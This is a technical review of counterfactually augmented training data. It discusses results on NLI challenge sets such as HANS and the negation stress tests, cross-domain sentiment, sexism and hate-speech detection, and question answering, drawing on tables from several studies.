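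Writing the edits isn't always the main expense. Stacey and colleagues used at most 10,000 training examples because companies charge more to fine-tune their models on more data. Under a fixed limit like this, each edit replaces another example, however little it cost to write, so the size-matched comparison is the right one.

### From BERT to current language models

A better pretrained model might need CAD less, because it can learn more from ordinary examples. Joshi and He compared BERT (2018) with RoBERTa (2019), which was pretrained on more text. They trained both on SNLI data and tested them on MultiNLI. Over five runs, BERT averaged 60.2% with CAD and 59.7% with an equal amount of unedited data. RoBERTa averaged 70.0% with CAD and 73.8% with the unedited data.

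BERT's 0.5-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and RoBERTa's score fell by 3.8 points, so there is no good evidence that CAD helped either model. RoBERTa's drop is more convincing than BERT's gain, although Huang and colleagues found roughly equal scores in a similar comparison. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa improved the unedited baseline by 14 points, far more than the edits changed either model's score.

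These figures are dated, because current language models can do NLI from a written instruction, without training examples for the task. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight of these models on MultiNLI and on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool earlier models, and then removed all the nouns from each example. The last two columns below show how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept without the nouns, so 100% means no loss and 0% means a fall to chance.

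| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | ANLI accuracy, three-round average | Kept without nouns, MultiNLI | Kept without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56% | 26% |
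| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43% | 38% |

Most of the prompted models beat the fine-tuned RoBERTa on ANLI, even though the version of RoBERTa used there had trained on ANLI. The scores probably understate what language models can now do, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model except Grok 4.7, which can't run without it. Grok had the best ANLI score, but they tested it on only 400 examples per task.

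The noun results suggest that the shortcuts CAD is meant to weaken are still useful to models not fine-tuned for the experiment. People often can't label a pair of sentences with the nouns missing, yet most of the models kept about half or more of their advantage over guessing on MultiNLI. To check that the models weren't just remembering the dataset, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new examples based on recent Wikipedia text. All eight models kept more of their accuracy on examples written in MultiNLI's style than on examples written without its best-known giveaways.

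Fine-tuning can make a language model worse on unfamiliar tests. Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash on 10,000 unedited SNLI examples. Gemini's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 92.6% on SNLI but fell from 76.9% to 65.9% on a group of harder NLI tests that includes ANLI. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 59.6% on the same group. The researchers chose these tests partly because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them, but this selection can't explain Gemini's larger drop.

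Even after this loss, Gemini scored 72.7%, 64.1% and 61.5% on the three ANLI rounds. The best of the older encoder models, DeBERTa-large, scored 53.2%, 41.5% and 37.1% after training on all of SNLI. A CAD experiment with a current language model therefore also needs the same model without fine-tuning as a baseline, because CAD might do less damage than unedited data but still leave the model worse than before fine-tuning.

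Recent evidence on HANS and human-written contrast sets is much scarcer. Stacey and colleagues used neither, nor did Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. HANS scores for prompted models would also need careful interpretation, because a bias towards one label raises the score on one half of the test and lowers it on the other. Prompted models can be strongly biased when the input is unusual. When nouns were removed from the input, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to at least 96% of the examples in MultiNLI and two other datasets.

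### Training a newer model on edits

The closest recent test of CAD at equal data size concerns question answering. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) trained small "student" models to imitate larger "teacher" models that answer questions about a passage. They used GPT-4o-mini to edit passages so that the correct answer changed, for example from one person to another. They kept an edit only if the teacher gave the new answer and relied on the passage for it. The students trained on 16 to 256 examples, either all unedited or half edited.

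The table gives the average F1 score without edits and then with them. F1 here measures how closely the words of the student's answer match those of the correct one.

| Test | T5-Base student | Qwen2.5-1.5B student |
|---|---|---|
| Passages altered to change the answer | 66.7 → 69.6 | 49.2 → 53.6 |
| Ordinary passages, same datasets | 66.4 → 69.3 | 66.2 → 67.7 |
| Ordinary passages, other datasets | 53.4 → 54.5 | 57.1 → 57.8 |

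The Qwen student gained 4.3 points on altered passages but only 0.7 points on other datasets. With only 16 training examples, the edits slightly lowered its average score on those datasets. The T5 student improved about as much on ordinary passages from the same datasets as on altered ones, but it also improved less on other datasets. Small gains with this little data are compatible with Joshi and He's finding that CAD helps most when examples are scarce.

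The baseline may have been unusually weak, though. Kehelella and Dutta trained it on the examples about which the teacher was least certain, and their own analysis found that such examples make poor training data for students. Half of the edited version consisted of examples that the teacher had already answered as intended. Unedited examples that were chosen at random, or that had passed a similar check, would have made a fairer baseline.

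The Qwen student is also tiny by current standards, and its task is not the kind of classification Kaushik and colleagues designed CAD for. Nobody seems to have repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with a current large language model. This would involve fine-tuning one copy of the model on CAD and another on an equal amount of unedited data, then comparing both with the original model on ANLI, HANS and contrast sets.

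## Results of human-edited data on purpose-built challenge sets

The NLI data that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers edited has seldom produced better results on challenge sets than the same amount of ordinary SNLI data, and it makes models worse on negation. CAD should help on these sets because it is supposed to weaken the shortcuts they target.

### HANS

Huang and colleagues tested their RoBERTa models on HANS but gave no detailed results because accuracy was "consistently below 3%". That figure presumably covers only the half of HANS where the correct label is non-entailment, since a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on the whole set. Joshi and He report scores below 10% on that half, both for models trained on unedited SNLI and for models trained on CAD.

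Scores this low are weak evidence about CAD's effect, because accuracy counts only the model's top answer. If CAD lowered a model's confidence that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors" from 99% to 60%, that would be a big improvement, but the model would still get the example wrong. A score near zero also leaves almost no room for CAD to lower it.

The low scores have other likely causes besides the edits. In slides by He, RoBERTa trained on all of MNLI, without any edits, scores 74.1% on the whole of HANS. If it gets nearly all the entailment examples right, it gets about 48% of the others right. Huang and colleagues trained on about 8,300 examples, while MNLI has 393,000. A small sample contains few examples that contradict the word-overlap assumption, and the same slides report that pretrained models can't generalise to challenge sets without such examples.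 Accuracy on HANS also keeps rising after accuracy on MNLI levels off. Huang and colleagues decided when to stop training using validation examples like the training data, so they may have stopped too early for HANS.

A high score on the non-entailment half of HANS can mislead too. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on ANLI and found that it got about 70% of the non-entailment examples right. Its overall accuracy on HANS was only 59.3%, so it must have got about 48% of the entailment examples right. Much of its apparent success came from answering "entailment" less often.

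### Stress tests and the GLUE diagnostics

Huang and colleagues also report results on Naik and colleagues' six stress tests and on the diagnostic set from GLUE, a benchmark of several language tasks. The diagnostic set's four categories are word meaning, sentence structure (who did what to whom), logic and background knowledge. Its score is the correlation between predicted and correct labels, where 1 is perfect.

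In most categories, CAD did about as well as the same amount of unedited SNLI data. Huang and colleagues single out no category in which it did better. (Qiu and colleagues' better average with CAD could hide a loss on one of the stress tests in it.)

The lack of a reported advantage for CAD matters more on the antonym and number tests than on the tests with spelling errors or very long premises, where nobody would expect label-changing edits to help. Editors often replaced one word with an incompatible one. When they rewrote a premise to turn entailment into contradiction, "sitting" and "standing" were among the words they most often removed and also among those they most often inserted, according to Kaushik and colleagues. They changed numbers and quantities too. If CAD taught a general skill, it should improve performance on the antonym and number tests, so the lack of a reported advantage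 there is evidence that it doesn't.

### How the edits strengthened the negation shortcut

Negation was the clear exception to the ties. Its stress test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, can mislead a model that associates "not" with contradiction. Huang and colleagues found that CAD did worse on this test than either the unedited sample or the 1,700 seeds alone. Because CAD consists of those seeds plus 6,664 edits, the second comparison shows that adding the edits did harm. Huang and colleagues guessed that the edits had strengthened an association already present in the seeds.

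Joshi and He checked this in two ways. First, they compared CAD with equal amounts of unedited SNLI data on the stress test and on a set of natural examples. The natural examples come from MNLI's development set and have "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis but are not labelled contradiction. The table gives accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Training data | Negation stress test | Natural MNLI examples |
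|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 57.5 (4.6) | 63.3 (3.8) |
| CAD | 49.6 (1.5) | 55.7 (4.2) |

The drops are nearly equal, at 7.9 and 7.6 points. The oddness of "and false is not true" can't be the whole explanation, because the natural examples have no added phrase and their negation is part of what the hypothesis means.

Some of each drop may be unrelated to negation. Joshi and He's RoBERTa also scored 3.8 points lower with CAD on MNLI as a whole, a loss about half the size of these drops. But Huang and colleagues found no general loss on MNLI, and CAD still did worse on negation, which suggests that at least part of the effect is specific to negation.

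Second, Joshi and He counted the labels in the training data. The shares below come from He's slides.

| Examples counted | Data | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | Seeds | 19% | 29% | 52% |
| | CAD | 19% | 14% | 66% |
| Over 90% of the hypothesis's words also in the premise | Seeds | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| | CAD | 77% | 13% | 10% |

A model that answers "contradiction" whenever an example contains a negation would be right on 52% of such examples in the seed data and 66% in the CAD, so the edits make this shortcut more accurate.

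This doesn't conflict with the theory of CAD, because pairing a seed with its edit cancels correlations only for words the editor leaves unchanged. If an editor adds "not" to make a hypothesis contradictory, the word appears only under the new label, so its correlation with that label isn't cancelled. Edits to premises should have helped, since they leave the hypothesis unchanged and so put the same "not" under all three labels. If the table's shares include those edits, the contradiction share for edited hypotheses alone must be above 66%.

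Each of the editors' examples is correct on its own. "I don't love dogs" does contradict "I love dogs". But "You don't love dogs" is neutral towards "I love dogs", which also entails "I don't fear dogs", at least on He's labelling. He describes negation as often necessary for finding the label but not sufficient. A sentiment classifier can safely ignore a film's genre, but an NLI model has to learn how "not" combines with the rest of the sentence. To learn this, it needs examples of negation under every label, and editors told to make a small change will tend to write the obvious contradiction.

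Rajani and colleagues found the same problem by looking up the training examples that BERT represented as most similar to a given test example. They trained BERT on the 1,666 seeds alone and then on the full CAD. One test hypothesis, "One man is dressed up for a night out while the other is not", has the correct label "neutral". BERT got this right after training on the seeds but answered "contradiction" after training on CAD. The four nearest CAD examples they show all contain "not", and three have the label "contradiction". A separate method for estimating each word's influence confirmed that "not" had the most weight. BERT's accuracy on all entailed hypotheses containing a negation fell by 10% with CAD, despite five times as much training data.

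In another of their examples, CAD helped. The premise describes a man in white and orange shirts jumping into the air, which entails the hypothesis "A man's feet are not touching the ground". BERT trained on the seeds predicted "contradiction", apparently because it associated colours with that label. After training on CAD, it predicted the correct label, and the nearest training examples were now entailed hypotheses such as "The man and woman are not sitting". So CAD had weakened the colour shortcut. BERT also didn't always treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, though on average that association had become stronger.

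It is unclear how much this would matter with more training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose shortcuts, then edited each one out of an example without changing the correct label and measured whether a classifier's prediction changed. They found that BERT trained on MNLI relied on nine of ten candidate shortcuts, including ones based on negation and word overlap. RoBERTa relied on six and was immune to the contradiction shortcuts that BERT used. Joshi and He's result shows that RoBERTa is not immune in general, but a much larger training set may protect it.

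### Word overlap

The edits skewed word overlap in a similar way. Among examples with very high overlap, the share labelled "entailment" rose from 66% in the seeds to 77% in CAD. One likely reason is that repeating the same words in both sentences is an easy way to make a premise entail a hypothesis. Almost any edit to either sentence also changes their overlap, so pairing seeds with their edited versions doesn't reliably cancel the skew.

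There is evidence that the skewed data changed how models handle negation, but none that it changed how they handle lexical overlap, because Joshi and He tested overlap only on HANS, where both kinds of model scored near zero. Rajani and colleagues write that CAD reduces the effect of lexical overlap, but their example of the improvement concerns colours, and the models they tested on HANS were trained on ANLI instead of CAD.

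### Training aimed at the weakness

HANS scores can rise a great deal when the added examples target word order. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) considers two explanations for why BERT does badly on HANS after training on MNLI. One is that pretraining did not teach BERT enough about syntax. The other is that BERT has the necessary knowledge, but too few MNLI examples show it that syntax matters for this task. If the second explanation is right, adding a few examples of one construction should also improve results on others.

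They wrote a program that finds MNLI sentences with a subject and an object and swaps the two. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They used the swapped sentences in two ways:

- In one version, they kept the original premise and replaced an entailed hypothesis with its swapped form. This is close to CAD, because a small edit to a training example changes its label.
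- In the other, they discarded the premise and paired the original hypothesis with its own swapped form, so that the two sentences differed in little except word order.

They labelled every new pair in both versions as not entailed. This label is sometimes wrong (if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer), and some of the swapped sentences are nonsense. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs to MNLI's training set, at most about 0.4% of its size.

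BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% throughout. On HANS's non-entailed examples for the word-overlap assumption, accuracy rose from 28% to 71% with 405 pairs of the second type and to 73% with 1,215. The version closer to CAD reached only 44%. Pairs made by turning active sentences into passive ones helped less than the best swaps, and randomly shuffled sentences with random labels gave no reliable benefit.

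The gain is smaller when the entailed examples are included. The next table compares BERT trained on MNLI alone with BERT trained on MNLI plus 1,215 pairs of the second type. The last column is the unweighted average of the previous two, and chance is 50%.

| HANS examples | Non-entailed | Entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All word-overlap examples | 28 → 73 | 96 → 77 | 62 → 75 |
| Subject and object swapped | 19 → 100 | – | – |
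| Prepositional phrases | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 70.5 → 87.5 |
| Relative clauses | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
| Conjunctions | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 73.5 |
| Passives | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 50.5 → 40 |
| All subsequence examples | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 | 52 → 54 |
| All constituent examples | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 | 56 → 57.5 |

Some of the improvement transferred. The added pairs consisted only of swaps, but BERT also got much better at examples with prepositional phrases and relative clauses. For example, it more often recognised that "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't entail "The doctors saw the manager". This supports the idea that BERT already had some of the syntactic knowledge but didn't use it until it was trained on the added pairs.

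There was almost no transfer to the other two HANS assumptions, that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words (a subsequence) or any complete constituent. Min and colleagues report a significant improvement on the non-entailed subsequence examples, but BERT lost nearly as much accuracy on the entailed ones. BERT did get much better at one construction, where a sentence such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" doesn't entail "The managers heard the secretary". Its accuracy on these examples rose from 2% to 50%.

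On passives, BERT's average fell below chance. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", even though the nouns change places. BERT accepted all such examples before the extra training but only 67% afterwards. It still usually accepted the false inference from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers", where the nouns stay in the same order. It may have learned that changing the order of the nouns rules out entailment, a rule that works for swaps but not for passives.

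All the added pairs also had the same label, which may explain the losses on entailed examples. When Min and colleagues used a mixture of 405 swaps and passives, some of which were entailed, accuracy on the entailed word-overlap examples was 92% instead of 77%. Overall HANS accuracy was 65%, compared with 63% for 405 swaps alone and 57% without added pairs.

These results are not directly comparable with those for human-edited CAD, because Min and colleagues added their pairs to all of MNLI, whereas the CAD models trained on a few thousand SNLI examples. Part of the difference on HANS must come from the amount and source of the ordinary training data.

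### Did CAD fail, or did the tests miss what it taught?

These results could mean that CAD fails to teach NLI, or that the challenge sets test things its editors never changed. The second explanation is more convincing for HANS, because reordering words was not among the editors' common changes. BERT trained on all of MNLI got only 19% of HANS's subject-object swaps right until its training data included a few hundred swapped sentences, so there is little reason to expect the same improvement from thousands of edits about colours, actions and numbers.

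He's slides also suggest that HANS exaggerates how much models depend on word overlap. BERT trained on MNLI got 12.9% of the non-entailed HANS examples right, but 82.5% of MNLI's own non-entailed examples with high overlap. A larger RoBERTa got 56.2% and 93.6%. A model that answered "entailment" whenever overlap was high would fail on both sets, so the models' trouble with HANS may come largely from unfamiliar constructions. Some of the MNLI examples may contain other cues, such as a negation in the premise only, so they are not a pure test either. Still, comparing CAD with unedited data on natural examples like these would have avoided the near-zero scores.

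Missing coverage doesn't explain the negation results, because editors did change negation. They changed it mostly in one direction, and what models learned from those edits made them perform worse.

Even for HANS, accepting the second explanation means giving up much of CAD's appeal, which according to He was that nobody would have to specify the spurious features in advance. If CAD helps only when editors happen to change the right things in a balanced way, someone has to tell them what to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that experts do this by guiding crowd workers towards known shortcuts.

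Other methods that target a known shortcut have also raised HANS scores. One, described by He, trains a classifier on the shortcut alone, then trains a second model to learn what the first one misses. On the non-entailed half of HANS, a measure that balances missed answers against false ones rose from 36.4 to about 48 when the first classifier used general features, such as the hypothesis alone. It rose to 57.7 with hand-designed features that capture overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava's method finds the shortcuts automatically, then balances the training examples by shortcut and label. It raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 points.

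### Narrow tests and narrow training

A high HANS score can also come from narrow training. McCoy and colleagues note that a model built from hand-written rules might do well on HANS. When they added examples built exactly like HANS to MNLI's training set, HANS scores improved, but they recognised that the models might just have memorised the thirty templates, so they repeated the training with some categories held back for testing.

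They also tested BERT on another word-overlap dataset, which uses comparatives, a different vocabulary and many implausible sentences. Min and colleagues say that the benefit of HANS-like training carried over to this dataset, but only for examples similar in length to those in HANS. Their own method reduces the risk of such narrow transfer because it takes its sentences from MNLI instead of templates. But a perfect score on subject-object swaps is weak evidence that a model has mastered word order when it scores only 13% on the non-entailed passives. A low HANS score is likewise weak evidence that CAD taught a model nothing.

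ANLI would be harder to pass in this way, because people wrote its examples freely and no template links them. No ANLI score appears to have been published for a model trained on human-edited CAD. Huang and colleagues left ANLI out because its writers were trying to fool a particular model. That is a reasonable concern when comparing different networks, but it matters less when comparing CAD with unedited data on the same network, since both versions would face the same disadvantage. A bigger problem might be that models trained on only 8,300 SNLI examples would score too low on ANLI for the comparison to reveal much, as happened with HANS.

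These NLI experiments couldn't have used CheckList, but its sentiment tests would suit models trained on the edited film reviews. Its simple negated sentences would show whether the film review edits, like the NLI edits, taught models to treat "not" as a sign of one label.

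## Results on naturally occurring text from other domains

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) has a better record on naturally occurring text, at least for sentiment. Classifiers trained on edited film reviews usually classify product reviews, business reviews and tweets more accurately than those trained on the same number of unedited film reviews. The people who wrote these texts never saw the editors' instructions, so the gain can't come from matching the editors' habits.

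### From film reviews to products, businesses and tweets

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on the 1,707 IMDb reviews and their edits and, separately, on about 3,400 unedited reviews. Each test set had equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The table gives accuracy after training on unedited reviews, then after training on CAD.

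| Test | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.5 → 79.3 | 74.3 → 78.6 | 68.9 → 71.4 | 80.0 → 83.3 |
| Twitter | 63.1 → 66.8 | 63.7 → 72.4 | 50.7 → 58.2 | 72.6 → 82.8 |
| Yelp | 81.9 → 85.6 | 82.3 → 86.3 | 72.0 → 73.7 | 84.3 → 86.6 |

Models trained on CAD score higher in all twelve comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points. The largest gain, for BERT on Twitter, is the least reliable. BERT scored 76.4% on tweets after training on only the 1,707 original reviews, 3.8 points higher than after training on twice as many. More film reviews shouldn't make a classifier worse, so BERT's score on tweets probably varies a lot between training runs.

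BERT's baseline may be too low on the other tests as well. The same researchers also used a saliency method, which estimates how much each word affects a classifier's output, to find the influential words in the 1,707 original reviews. They then replaced a tenth of those words with random ones. BERT trained on the damaged reviews scored 82.4% on Amazon, 82.6% on Twitter and 88.3% on Yelp, about as good as with CAD, using half as many reviews and no counterfactual edits. Slight damage to the text might stop BERT from memorising its training reviews, or the run on undamaged reviews may have gone badly. Either way, the BERT comparison probably overstates what the counterfactual edits add. The SVM's scores barely changed when it was trained on the damaged reviews, so its gains of 3.7 to 4.8 points from CAD are better evidence.

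Fan and colleagues also tested RoBERTa and added SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. The next table gives their scores with the seeds alone and then with CAD. CAD has twice as much data, so part of each gain may come from the extra reviews, although Fan and colleagues report that CAD also generally beat an equal amount of unedited data.

| Classifier | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
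| Bi-LSTM | 64.5 → 65.6 | 61.7 → 71.6 | 62.3 → 74.7 |
| BERT | 82.8 → 84.7 | 88.0 → 90.0 | 85.5 → 90.6 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 → 85.5 | 91.5 → 94.3 | 93.0 → 94.9 |

SST-2 is the closest of the three to IMDb in topic, yet all three classifiers gain least on it, and RoBERTa loses accuracy. The linear model predicts this, because links between genre and sentiment are more likely to hold in other film reviews. But SST-2 consists of single sentences, and the difference in length from IMDb reviews might matter more than the topic.

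### Can a program write the edits?

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues also tested four style-transfer programs, which rewrite a sentence in a different style while trying to keep its content, as replacements for the human editors. They used the programs to reverse the sentiment of reviews, then trained on both the originals and the rewrites. CAD did better in all 48 comparisons. The paper reports that adding the programs' rewrites "often" beat training on the same amount of unedited data, but its results show this in only 8 of the 48 cases, six of them on Twitter.

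The automatic rewriting seems to have been poor. BERT trained only on one program's output scored 37.9% on the original IMDb test reviews, compared with 80.4% when trained only on human edits. Many of the rewritten reviews probably kept their old sentiment but were given a new label. The comparison therefore shows that bad edits don't help, but it doesn't show that good edits have to be written by people.

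A more careful automatic method worked about as well as human editing. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) used a dictionary to find each review's sentiment words and ranked them by their influence on a classifier. Their program then deleted the most influential words or replaced them with words of the opposite sentiment suggested by a language model. BERT trained on the originals and these edits scored 84.7% on Amazon, 83.8% on Twitter and 87.9% on Yelp, between 1.0 and 1.4 points higher than with human edits. The SVM scored 2.9 points higher with the automatic edits than with human edits on Twitter, and slightly lower on Amazon and Yelp.

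BERT did better on other domains when the edits stayed close to the original reviews. When Yang and colleagues used only the edits that failed their similarity threshold, its scores fell to 79.5%, 73.8% and 79.0%. The scores on Amazon and Yelp were lower than those from training on unedited reviews.

### Which words carry over

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues then tested their linear model's prediction that noise in the edited words would hurt performance on other domains more than noise elsewhere. They divided the words of each original review into those its editor had changed and those the editor had not. They replaced a growing share of one group with random words and trained classifiers on the noisy reviews, repeating this five times at each noise level. The table gives average accuracy without noise and with every word in one group replaced.

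| Classifier and test | No noise | Edited words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 |
| SVM, Twitter | 62.5 | 50.1 | 66.4 |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT, IMDb | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT, Twitter | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.7 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

(The paper elsewhere gives 80.0% for an SVM trained on the same number of original reviews, so the 87.8% may come from a different set of test reviews.)

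The SVM behaves as predicted. Without the edited words, it still labels about three-quarters of film reviews correctly but does little or no better than guessing on everything else. It evidently learned patterns from the unedited words that are specific to films. Without the unedited words, it does worse on films and better on all three new domains.

BERT's results only partly support the prediction. Replacing the edited words hurt its performance more than replacing the unedited words, but both hurt. The unedited words make up most of each review, so replacing them all meant BERT trained on nearly all random text. BERT improved on Amazon and Yelp when the researchers replaced only a tenth of the unedited words, but it often improved when they damaged other groups of words too.

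The researchers repeated the experiment with words chosen by attention weights, which indicate the parts of a text a network draws on most. The SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell from 79.9% to 75.9% when they replaced the chosen words and to 74.4% when they replaced the rest. The sharp difference between the two groups therefore depends on how the words are chosen. Human editors seem to pick words whose connection with sentiment holds in other domains. However, none of these classifiers was trained on edited reviews, so the experiment supports the proposed reason for CAD's gains but doesn't test CAD directly.

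### Sexism and hate speech

The same trade-off between domains appears in the detection of abusive posts. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained BERT and logistic regression, a simple word-weighting classifier, to detect sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They replaced half of the original training data for sentiment and hate speech, and a quarter for sexism, with human-edited examples, keeping the total size the same. None of the test sets included edited examples.

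The table gives macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, for models trained on unedited data and then on CAD. The other-domain tests use tweets for sentiment and hate speech, and posts from the EXIST shared task for sexism.

| Task | BERT, same domain | BERT, other domain | Logistic regression, same domain | Logistic regression, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.74 |
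| Sexism | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

CAD lowers every score in the training domain but raises every score outside it. Sen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers trained on unedited data use features that help only on their own dataset. The CAD classifiers also saw fewer unedited examples from the training domain, which could explain some of the drop in their scores there.

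BERT's largest gain was on sexism, where its F1 score for the sexist class rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Given the macro F1 scores, its score for the non-sexist class must have been about 0.70 both times. These figures imply that BERT trained on CAD correctly flagged about 13 more posts in every 100 than the baseline did, but also wrongly flagged about 7 more, which the average doesn't show. For hate speech, the same calculation gives no clear change in false alarms. Both versions of BERT wrongly flagged roughly a third of the harmless tweets.

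The edits to the sexist posts may explain the extra false alarms. About 79% of them changed a gender word. For example, an editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". No harmless posts were edited to make them sexist. A classifier could learn from these edits that the word "females" makes a post sexist, whatever the post says about them. Sen and colleagues warn that giving more weight to identity terms can lead a classifier to flag harmless posts, including people's reports of abuse they have received. A general sample of posts is a weak test of this, because harmless posts with identity terms may make up only a small part of it.

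Sen and colleagues also looked at which words logistic regression weighted most heavily. When it was trained on CAD, more of its top words came from lists of emotional words, gender words or slurs. This is only moderate evidence of better features, because they used the same lists to identify the main kinds of edit. They also compiled a list of words that are frequent in both domains and informative about the labels in the new one. By this measure, CAD's advantage was much smaller for sentiment and sexism. For hate speech, the classifier trained on unedited data often had more of these words among its top words, even though it did worse on the new domain.

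### Question answering

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, applied counterfactual augmentation to SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a span of an accompanying passage. Their "counterfactuals" depart much further from the original questions than the edits discussed so far. For each seed question, a retrieval system found another passage, and a language model wrote a new question and answer about it. Filtering left roughly 50,000 to 70,000 examples per method. They compared these methods with RGF, an earlier one that stays closer to the original question.

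They trained RoBERTa on SQuAD with and without the new examples, then tested it on six other datasets. Five are ordinary question-answering datasets, and the sixth is an adversarial version of SQuAD, which is not a natural domain shift. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, for RGF and three of the six language models. The last row averages the gain over the five ordinary datasets.

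| Test | SQuAD only | RGF | LLaMA | GPT-NeoxT | Flan-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 39.1 | 45.0 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 42.9 |
| HotpotQA | 48.2 | 52.9 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| Natural Questions | 41.9 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| NewsQA | 42.2 | 43.0 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| BioASQ | 47.9 | 50.5 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| Average gain | – | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

The gains are substantial on every dataset except NewsQA, but the baseline was trained on tens of thousands fewer questions. Without a baseline that adds an equal number of ordinary new questions, we cannot tell whether basing each new question on a seed question contributed to the gains.

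Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the larger gains to more diverse questions, which differ more from their seeds in wording and meaning. The evidence is weak. RGF's questions are the least diverse and Flan-T5-XXL's are among the most diverse, yet their gains over all six tests are almost identical, at 2.94 and 2.95 points. Across the seven sets of questions, the correlation between dissimilarity in meaning and average gain is only about 0.35, which could easily be chance with so few sets.

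The generators may also have added knowledge of the new domains. GPT-NeoxT gave the best result on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, and Sachdeva and colleagues think this is because its pretraining included medical papers. RGF's question generator was trained on Natural Questions, one of the test datasets. A human editor who only revises film reviews adds much less information about the test domain.

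### What a gain on natural text means

A classifier that does better on Yelp reviews is more useful for sorting Yelp reviews, which is all some users need to know. Results on edited pairs and challenge sets can't establish this. But the Yelp score doesn't show which features the classifier used, and some may be spurious features that happen to work in both domains. CAD can also raise the score just by making the classifier ignore film-specific words, without teaching it anything new about how people express opinions.

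The practical value of training on CAD depends on the mix of labels. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues balanced their test sets, whereas real collections of reviews may be mostly positive. Fan and colleagues found that RoBERTa trained on CAD was especially likely to call positive SST-2 sentences negative, an error that would lower accuracy more in such a collection. Similarly, on a platform where one post in a hundred is sexist, the extra false alarms calculated above would far outnumber the extra correct detections.

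### Why sentiment transfers better than NLI

Huang and colleagues found that RoBERTa did no better on MultiNLI when trained on CAD than when trained on the same amount of unedited data. But Fan and colleagues report that CAD generally did beat equal amounts of unedited data on MultiNLI, except with the Bi-LSTM, so the contrast with sentiment isn't entirely settled. The evidence for sentiment is still more consistent.

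One possible explanation is that sentiment words keep their meaning across domains. "Excellent" is praise whether it describes a film, a toaster or a restaurant. NLI has few words like this, because the label depends on how two sentences relate. A hypothesis containing "sitting" can contradict one premise and follow from another. The SVM noise experiment supports the sentiment part of this explanation, since the edited words were the ones that transferred. Yang and colleagues' results are also consistent with it, because their program chose words from a general sentiment dictionary and its edits transferred well.

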